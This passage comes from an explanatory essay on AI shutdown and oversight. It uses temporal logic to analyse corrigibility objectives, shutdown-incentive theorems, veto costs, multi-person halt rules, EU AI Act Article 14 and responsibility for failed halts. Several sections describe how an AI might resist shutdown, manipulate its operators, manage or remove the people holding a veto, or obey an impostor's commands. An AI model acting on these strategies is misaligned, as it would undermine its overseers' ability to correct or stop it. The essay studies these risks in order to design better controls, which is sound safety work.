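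Of the four criteria, the requirement to preserve the programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system is the closest to ATL. The standing ability to halt expresses the shutdown half, provided that "halted" covers every copy and subagent. However, the original wording also requires any new agents the system creates to be corrigible, so they must meet all four criteria, including the ban on manipulation, which we can't translate into ATL.

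### A switch test among the AI's objectives

Aran Nayebi's design in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* puts an ability test inside the AI's own objectives. There are five, in order of priority:

1. wait for the human's approval;
2. leave the off switch working;
3. say only true things;
4. avoid irreversible effects;
5. do the task.

The AI maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights α₁ to α₅ chosen so that no gain on the task can outweigh a loss on the safety objectives. For example, waiting adds α₁ to the sum, while acting without approval or switching itself off subtracts α₁, so failing to wait lowers the sum by 2α₁. The design requires this loss to exceed 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅, the most the AI could gain from truthfulness, low impact and the task, where B is a cap on the task's utility. With weights of 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1 and B = 1, the loss is 20 and the largest possible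 gain is 19.

The second objective uses a one-step test. The switch works in a state if, when the AI waits and the human replies "off", the next state is a shut-down state. This amounts to ⟨⟨h⟩⟩X halted with the AI restricted to waiting. The AI loses utility if its move changes its estimate of the probability that the switch works.

The test as written has two problems. Its definition of "shut down" includes every state that follows when the AI waits and the human replies "off", so every state passes the test, including one with a broken switch. A designer would have to define shutdown independently, for instance as "no process is running". Even with a corrected test, the penalty depends only on the size of the change, so an AI would be penalized as much for repairing a broken switch as for breaking a working one, which conflicts with the criterion about repairs.

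Nayebi proves that, in a single round, every optimal policy waits whenever it can, leaves the switch as it is, tells no lies, minimizes its impact and otherwise does the task as well as possible. This holds however information is divided between the AI and the human. But in the earlier example of a human deleting files, always waiting lowers the average payoff unless the AI also tells the human which kind of code it has written.

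The truthfulness objective requires only that every sentence the AI says is true, so the AI can get a full score while staying silent or reporting only reassuring facts. To show that the human benefits, Nayebi therefore has to assume that the overseer is vigilant and that shutdown has non-negative expected utility. Without those assumptions, a policy can be corrigible but harmful, or beneficial but not corrigible.

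A further theorem covers interactions that last many rounds, with objectives that the AI has learned imperfectly. It gives an upper bound, proportional to the errors in learning and planning, on the probability that the AI ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. But the theorem assumes that each safety margin exceeds 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. Since the margin for irreversible effects is smaller than α₄ and M is larger than 4α₄, γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/8, so γ must be below 1/9. The guarantee therefore covers only an AI that values a reward one step ahead at less than a ninth of the same reward now, and such an AI could hardly plan.

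The objectives also have to stay in place. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent an attacker might have modified, whether that agent will ever violate the conditions, but checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

### Would an AI interfere?

How much of this machinery people need depends on how strong an AI's incentive to interfere with shutdown would be.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Suppose the agent values running at 10 and being off at 0, and the chance of a press is 30% if it leaves the button alone and 10% if it tries to prevent one. Leaving the button alone then has an expected value of 7, and trying to prevent a press has an expected value of 9. Thornley's first theorem generalises this example. Under six conditions on its preferences,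 an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will reliably try to cause it.

An agent with no preference either way would leave the button alone, but the second theorem suggests that useful agents will rarely be indifferent. For example, an agent that discovers facts might have a short run or a long one, with 0 to 5 discoveries in each. It prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2, it must prefer a short run with 4 facts to that long run. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long run, it can be indifferent about at most 6. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one of the runs and so has a reason to influence the button.

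According to the third theorem, an agent that will give up something now for a larger gain later will also, in some cases, give up something now to influence the button later. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up.

Thornley uses the theorems as a guide to solutions, because an agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of the conditions. One condition it might violate is completeness, which requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent that violates completeness might have no preference between runs of different lengths.

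Removing the incentive to avoid shutdown isn't always enough. Under utility indifference, the AI gets a compensating reward when people shut it down, so it gains nothing by avoiding shutdown. In an example in *Human Control*, such an AI still manipulates its human operator, because manipulation earns it reward on its normal task. The operator then sometimes fails to request a needed shutdown, and the operator's expected utility is −1/4, which is worse than shutting the AI down.

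*Revisiting the shutdown problem* replies that Thornley's first theorem describes an agent nobody has asked to shut down. A dog may want to eat something disgusting it finds on the pavement, but still prefer to drop it when told to. For an AI, a request to shut down is also evidence about the risk of catastrophe. Suppose running is worth 10, a catastrophe is worth −1,000, and the AI puts the chance of one at 0.1%. Continuing is then worth about 9. If a request to shut down raises the AI's estimate to 5%, continuing is worth −40.5, so the AI does better to shut down.

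The reply adds that an AI that respects people's wishes would not be indifferent to whether it had defied a request, though such indifference is one of Thornley's six conditions. Thornley doubts that training could make an AI's aversion to manipulating the shutdown button strong and general enough to rely on. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* answers that developers would need to train this specific aversion only if the AI were already disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore pleas to stop, which nobody has shown. The paper grants that some current models resist shutdown, but notes that the most comprehensive experiment included no task in which continuing would do significant harm.

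The reply works best for requests already made. It is weaker for an AI that acts earlier, before any request has warned it of danger. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* itself lists not preventing requests among the things a safe agent must do, and hiding evidence or fostering dependence would happen at that earlier stage.

It also warns that solving a problem that may not exist can make agents perform worse. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. In one small grid example, an agent can press a button to extend its run from two steps to five and collect two coins instead of one. An ordinary agent extends the run. An agent trained to be neutral does so only half the time, and would do the same if the longer run offered a thousand coins.

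*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers the standing possibility of a request rather than requests themselves. If an AI expects people to override it with probability v and would lose L when they do, its expected loss from their veto is vL. Clark divides the power of the veto into capacity (the switch exists and somebody can throw it) and propensity (how likely people are to use it). ATL's ability operator expresses only capacity.

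An AI can respond to this cost by complying, making itself indispensable, influencing its overseers or removing them. Clark mainly argues that a benevolent goal rules out fewer of these responses than people assume. An AI whose goal is human welfare can't achieve it by destroying humanity, but it may still gain by managing the few people who hold the veto. If 100 people oversee a system that serves a million, and the AI averages welfare over everyone, harm to the overseers' autonomy gets a weight of only 1 in 10,000. The harm isn't diluted this way under theories of welfare that count unaccountable power as a harm to everyone subject to it.

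Clark also gives a reason the incentive may be weak. With v = 10% and L = 100, the veto lowers the AI's expected payoff by 10, so an influence campaign that lowers it by 4 might be worthwhile. If v falls to 3%, the veto lowers the payoff by only 3, and the campaign can't be worthwhile. An AI that gives people little reason to intervene may therefore do best by complying.

All of this assumes a "settled" agent, one that sees no value in an override as information about its goal or as a way to catch its mistakes. The agent in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* does see such value, as does the robot that waits in the off-switch game. So the disagreement is largely about whether trained systems will treat human intervention as useful correction or as pure loss. Clark concedes that people disagree about how common settled agents are, and that nobody has tested whether AI systems regard their own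 competence as settled.

### A halt that does not depend on the AI's goals

People can want a guaranteed ability to halt a system without resolving that dispute. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, can't prevent anyone from shutting it down, so, as Thornley observes, whether it shuts down depends only on what people want, whatever goals MuZero may have. More powerful agents may be able to disable their off switches. But if ∀G⟨⟨h⟩⟩X halted is true in an accurate model of such an agent, people can still halt it, even if they are mistaken about its goals.

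A guaranteed ability to stop the AI also makes the AI's task harder, because it has to keep persuading the operator not to press for as long as the stop line works, whereas it would have to cut the line only once. In the example at the start of this section, the manipulative system could run forever if it cut the line. With the line intact, the operator halts it within 22 steps with probability 90%, despite pressing after only 10% of pleas.

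That calculation assumes that each plea has an independent chance of failing. But an operator who has fallen for an argument once may fall for it every time, and people tend to become more dependent on a system as they use it. An AI that can't touch the switch may also put more effort into influencing the person who controls it. A stop mechanism therefore works best when the operator has information that the AI can't edit and a fallback that people keep in use. The hospital could halt its scheduling system for one shift a month and run the wards from the paper rota. The managers would learn how much disruption a halt causes while the disruption is still small, and the staff would remember how to work without the system.

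## Who may halt the system, and who answers for it

So far the human side has been a single player, h. In a real hospital, the people who could halt the scheduling system might include the night manager, the IT department and the company that runs the servers, and they may disagree. In ATL, we can treat each of them as a separate player and ask which coalitions can force a halt.

A coalition never loses an ability by gaining a member. Real committees often get worse at acting as they grow, but the formula doesn't reflect this because it assumes that members choose their strategies together and keep to them.

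Suppose two officers each have a red and a green button, and the system halts if both press the same colour. The formula ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩X halted is true, because the system halts if both press red. But if the officers are in different buildings, haven't agreed on a colour and each pick one at random, they fail half the time.

People may also refuse to play their part. *The Law of Stop* describes the effort to contain the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008. Containment required antivirus companies, domain registries and internet service providers to act together, but nobody had authority over all of them. One participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

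### Two keys

Some halts are costly enough that no single person should be able to order one. With officers o₁ and o₂, a two-person rule is

∀G(¬halted → (⟨⟨o₁, o₂⟩⟩X halted ∧ ¬⟨⟨o₁⟩⟩X halted ∧ ¬⟨⟨o₂⟩⟩X halted)).

Whenever the system is running, the two officers together can halt it at the next step, and neither can do so alone. The formula includes the condition "¬halted" because once a system is off for good, anyone can guarantee that it will be off at the next step. A switch that works only when both officers turn their keys in the same step satisfies the formula, as long as the AI can't interfere with the switch or shut itself down.

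"Neither alone" is weaker than it looks, though, because ¬⟨⟨o₁⟩⟩X halted means only that o₁ cannot *guarantee* a halt. It is true even of a system in which the AI can choose to accept a single key, because the AI can also refuse it. If the second officer's consent is meant to be necessary, the requirement should be ¬⟨⟨o₁, a⟩⟩X halted, which means that o₁ and the AI together can't force a halt without o₂.

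With two keys, either officer can also block a halt by doing nothing. Suppose each officer independently supports 90% of the halts that are necessary and 5% of those that aren't:

| Who must agree | Necessary halts that happen | Unnecessary halts that happen |
|---|---|---|
| either of two officers | 99% | 9.75% |
| both of two officers | 81% | 0.25% |
| any two of three officers | 97.2% | 0.73% |

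The last rule looks best here, because no single officer can force a halt or block one. An AI system that tries to talk its overseers out of a halt has to persuade two people instead of one. But it is optimistic to assume that the officers judge independently, since the same misleading report may convince all three.

### Keeping outsiders out

A halt can be an attack, so people without authority shouldn't be able to cause one. Let E be the coalition of all outsiders. The natural requirement is

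∀G(¬halted → ¬⟨⟨E⟩⟩X halted).

Since a smaller coalition can't do more than a larger one, this covers every outsider and every group of outsiders. It also rules out attacks that take several steps, because any strategy that forces a halt reaches a running state from which one more step forces the halt.

But *The Law of Stop* reports a case that the formula misses. A stranger changed his display name to that of an AI agent's owner and gave the agent instructions. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. In ATL's sense, the stranger had no ability to halt the agent, because the agent could have ignored him.

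To exclude such cases, we have to add the AI to the outsiders' coalition and require ¬⟨⟨E, a⟩⟩X halted. No agent that can shut itself down meets this requirement, so it conflicts with designs in which the machine stops itself in an emergency. *The Law of Stop* argues that the mechanism that checks and carries out stop commands should work independently of the agent. The agent then could not obey an impostor's command or refuse a real one.

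### One final word

Two people can't both have final control over whether a system halts, because ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X halted and ⟨⟨2⟩⟩X¬halted can't both be true in the same state.

1. Then person 1 has a move that leads to a halt whatever person 2 does, and person 2 has a move that keeps the system running whatever person 1 does.
2. If they make these moves in the same step, the next state is both halted and not halted, which is impossible.

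The same proof works for any two coalitions with no member in common. A company therefore can't give both its safety officer the power to stop a system at any moment and its operations director the power to keep it running. If the company promises both powers in its rules, at least one won't work on the actual equipment, and the company may not find out which until the two people disagree.

What it can do is divide the final word over time. Suppose an operator o can halt the system at once and a review board b decides whether it restarts. If the operator keeps the standing power ∀G⟨⟨o⟩⟩X halted, the board's decision is worth little, since the operator can halt the system again as soon as it restarts. The operator's power has to lapse for as long as the board's clearance is in force:

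∀G(¬cleared → ⟨⟨o⟩⟩X halted)

∀G⟨⟨b⟩⟩F(cleared ∧ ¬halted).

The drawback is that the operator needs the board's help to halt the system during a clearance. Someone has to be able to reach the board at any hour if something goes wrong.

*The Law of Stop* proposes a similar limit on emergency orders from public authorities. Each order would expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that it was necessary. The article finds no existing instrument that specifies who may authorise a return to service.

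### Article 14, phrase by phrase

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system can intervene in its operation or "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", so that it halts in a safe state. We can write much of this in ATL, with o as the overseer.

- **Interrupt.** The weakest reading is ∀G⟨⟨o⟩⟩F halted. The phrase contains no deadline, so a halt that takes a week would satisfy it.
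- **A "stop" button.** As before, a button takes two formulas: ∀G⟨⟨o⟩⟩X pressed, and another about what follows a press.
- **A similar procedure.** This could be any strategy with several steps. If the procedure has to be one that a person can follow, the formula needs a limit on the strategy's size, and the Act supplies no number.
- **Allows the system to come to a halt.** Read literally, this might mean only that a halt is possible after a press, ∀G(pressed → ∃F halted). An AI that can ignore the button passes that test if it can also obey. The purpose of the rule clearly calls for ∀G(pressed → ∀F halted).
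- **In a safe state.** We can replace "halted" with "halted ∧ safe", but somebody has to decide which states are safe.

Put together, the requirement becomes

∀G⟨⟨o⟩⟩X pressed ∧ ∀G(pressed → ∀F(halted ∧ safe)).

The Act does not define a safe state, and defining one for an AI agent is difficult. *The Law of Stop* shows why by listing six places where someone might interrupt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. If the model stops, other systems may still carry out instructions it has already issued. If the program's server stops, the program can restart elsewhere. A power cut may destroy the logs that investigators need.

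Different firms usually control these places, so the overseer in Article 14 may be unable to force a full halt alone. It may take the deployer, the model's provider and a cloud company acting together, even though nobody chose to require all three.

The duty is also not yet in force. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but according to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed it. As the law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, sets out, the rules for high-risk systems now apply from

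- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics;
- 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

Many AI agents may never fall under Article 14, which applies only to high-risk systems. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk. An agent is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas.

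### Being able to halt and being allowed to

*The Law of Stop* mainly criticizes the Act for requiring a stop button without settling who may order its use, on what evidence and with what consequences. The provider must build the button, and the deployer must ensure that someone oversees the system. A separate article requires the deployer to suspend use when it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used according to the instructions. But the provider writes those instructions, and the deployer has no independent means of finding such risks.

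ATL formulas don't settle who may halt the system or who answers for it, because ⟨⟨o⟩⟩ describes only what o can do. An intern who knows the password can halt the system without permission, and a director who has permission may not know the password. If the modeller gives stopping moves only to people with permission, the model no longer distinguishes ability from permission, and it leaves out the intern's ability to halt the system.

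In practice, ability and authority do not always coincide. *The Law of Stop* examines 1,213 incidents of AI harm, coded by two language models, and finds that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop would have been possible, what was missing was mostly legal authority for informational, economic or social harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and for agents. Checking ATL properties before deployment could have exposed a lack of technical means, but not a lack of legal authority. Because the coding depends on the two models' judgement, the broad pattern is more reliable than the percentages.

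Legally requiring a human overseer can make things worse. *The Law of Stop* cites Ben Green's study of 41 oversight policies, which concludes that such policies make the use of algorithms look legitimate by relying on checks that people cannot perform. A true ability formula could give a system the same false legitimacy if a real operator could not carry out the strategy that makes it true.

### Meaningful human control

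Philosophers ask for more than a working switch. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners wanted people to stay in control of decisions to use force and morally responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to say what such control consists of. They propose two necessary conditions:

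- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** for any outcome, it is possible to trace responsibility back to at least one person along the chain of design and operation, someone with a proper moral understanding of what the system does.

An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on may satisfy ⟨⟨h⟩⟩X halted, but lacks meaningful control in this sense. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give this operator as an example of someone who is "in the loop" without enough information or options.

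Tracking, which requires a system to respond to the right reasons, is independent of anyone's ability to halt it. A car that brakes for pedestrians responds to the right reasons even if nobody can stop it remotely, and adding a stop button to a car that ignores pedestrians would not make it do so.

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that tracking is too strict a requirement for control. Suppose your office thermostat senses how warm you feel and adjusts the room to suit you, but you can change its settings only in the early morning. One day you wear a thick sweater, so the thermostat lowers the temperature, even though a colleague who falls ill in the cold is visiting. The thermostat doesn't respond to your moral reason to keep the room warm. Wood holds that you still controlled it and just forgot about your colleague.

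Wood also objects to requiring live human control over each attack, which he calls a ban in disguise. The requirement would forbid anti-missile systems that militaries have used for decades and that often fire without a person in the loop. Commanders can instead exercise control in advance. Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from heavy farm machinery. A commander who can't recall it after launch can still limit its use to places without farms, or to nighttime, when the farmers are at home.

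In ATL terms, ⟨⟨h⟩⟩G¬harm could be true before the launch, because the commander can choose a safe time and place, but ∀G⟨⟨h⟩⟩X halted is false, because nobody can stop the weapon in flight. Wood is right that control exercised before launch is real control, and it may be enough for a weapon with a short range and a fixed set of sensors. But the argument depends on people being able to limit in advance what the system might do, and Wood explicitly excludes systems that keep learning after deployment. An AI agent with internet access and a week-long task is much harder to limit in advance, so its overseers have a greater need to be able to halt it while it is running.

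### Answering for what one could have prevented

Tracing requires somebody who can answer for the outcome, and logicians have tried to define when a person's choices make them answerable. De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, do so for an agent that acts in an uncertain environment, using a temporal logic for finite paths. They define causal responsibility, which they regard as necessary for moral and legal responsibility. It comes in two main forms:

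- An agent is **actively responsible** for an outcome if its choice forces that outcome whatever the environment does.
- An agent is **passively responsible** if the outcome happens and the agent could have prevented it by choosing differently, given what the environment chose.

Their example is a robot that looks after a plant. If the plant dies when no rain has fallen and the robot hasn't watered it, the robot is passively responsible, because watering would have saved the plant.

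For oversight, the operator is the agent and the AI is the environment. Let x be the operator's actual strategy and y the AI's. In the notation of strategy logic, the operator is passively responsible for harm if

(h, x)(a, y) F harm ∧ ∃x′ (h, x′)(a, y) G¬harm.

The alternative x′ only has to work against the y that the AI actually used. Passive responsibility therefore doesn't require that the operator had a strategy that works against every y, so someone who was merely unlucky can be passively responsible. In the earlier system with two stop codes and two modes that look alike, an operator who types B in mode A is passively responsible for the failed halt, because typing A would have worked.

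De Giacomo and colleagues account for bad luck with a stricter notion, *inexcusable* passive responsibility. It requires an alternative that would have prevented the outcome and that dominates the agent's actual choice, meaning that it would succeed in every case where the actual choice would. Typing A doesn't dominate typing B, because B is the right code in mode B, so the operator who guessed wrong has an excuse. An operator who needed an immediate halt and typed nothing has no excuse, because either code might have caused a halt and waiting could not.

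Under these definitions, a proof that the operator can prevent harm also proves that the operator has no excuse if harm happens. Suppose a model checker has proved ⟨⟨h⟩⟩G¬harm, and harm happens anyway. The operator is passively responsible because the winning strategy would have prevented the harm whatever the AI did. The responsibility is inexcusable because a winning strategy also dominates every other strategy.

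It is fair to blame the operator for not halting the system only if the operator could have followed the winning strategy. Standard ATL ignores limits on sight and speed, so the strategy might depend on facts the operator couldn't see or require a response within 20 milliseconds. An ability formula used to assign blame should therefore count only strategies the operator could recognise, remember and carry out in time. Even then, the operator may have had a good reason not to act, such as the harm halting would have caused.

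A further difficulty is that investigators see only what happened. They may learn from a log that the AI did damage while the operator waited, but not what it would have done if the operator had pressed the button. De Giacomo and colleagues hold an agent responsible on the basis of a history if the agent would be responsible under *at least one* environment strategy that fits the history. By this standard, the operator is responsible even if the AI would in fact have blocked the button press. A court that wanted to protect operators could instead require responsibility under *every* strategy that fits the log.

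### Too many people to blame, or none

The number of people who have to act also affects who is responsible. *The Law of Stop* recounts that in February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and got caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. If stopping the escalator earlier would have saved him, every rider who passed in time is passively responsible, because each could have stopped it alone. How much blame each deserves depends on what they noticed and understood, which the definition does not cover.

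The result is reversed when a halt requires both officers to turn their keys. Suppose both have decided never to do so, and harm follows. Given o₂'s choice, o₁ could not have prevented the harm, and the same is true of o₂ given o₁'s choice. Neither is passively responsible, although the pair is if we treat it as a single agent. An organisation that adopts a two-person rule should therefore decide in advance who answers for the harm if neither person orders a halt.

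Gardhouse and colleagues describe a similar "many-hands problem" for AI agents, which arises because several companies share in building and deploying them. The Act can also make a company responsible for a system it is unable to stop. According to *The Law of Stop*, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it takes over the provider's duties, but the original company may still run the model and be the only one able to stop it.

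In practice, the blame tends to fall on whoever sat at the controls. *The Law of Stop* borrows the term "liability sponge" for a person who takes the blame without having had control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that holding people responsible when they lacked real control is unfair and may also fail in court, since criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

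The tracing condition lets investigators consider people who made earlier decisions. Suppose the operator of the two-code system would have typed the right code if the screen had shown the mode. The designer could have added that display, so the designer is passively responsible for the failed halt. Unlike the operator, the designer also had time to think.
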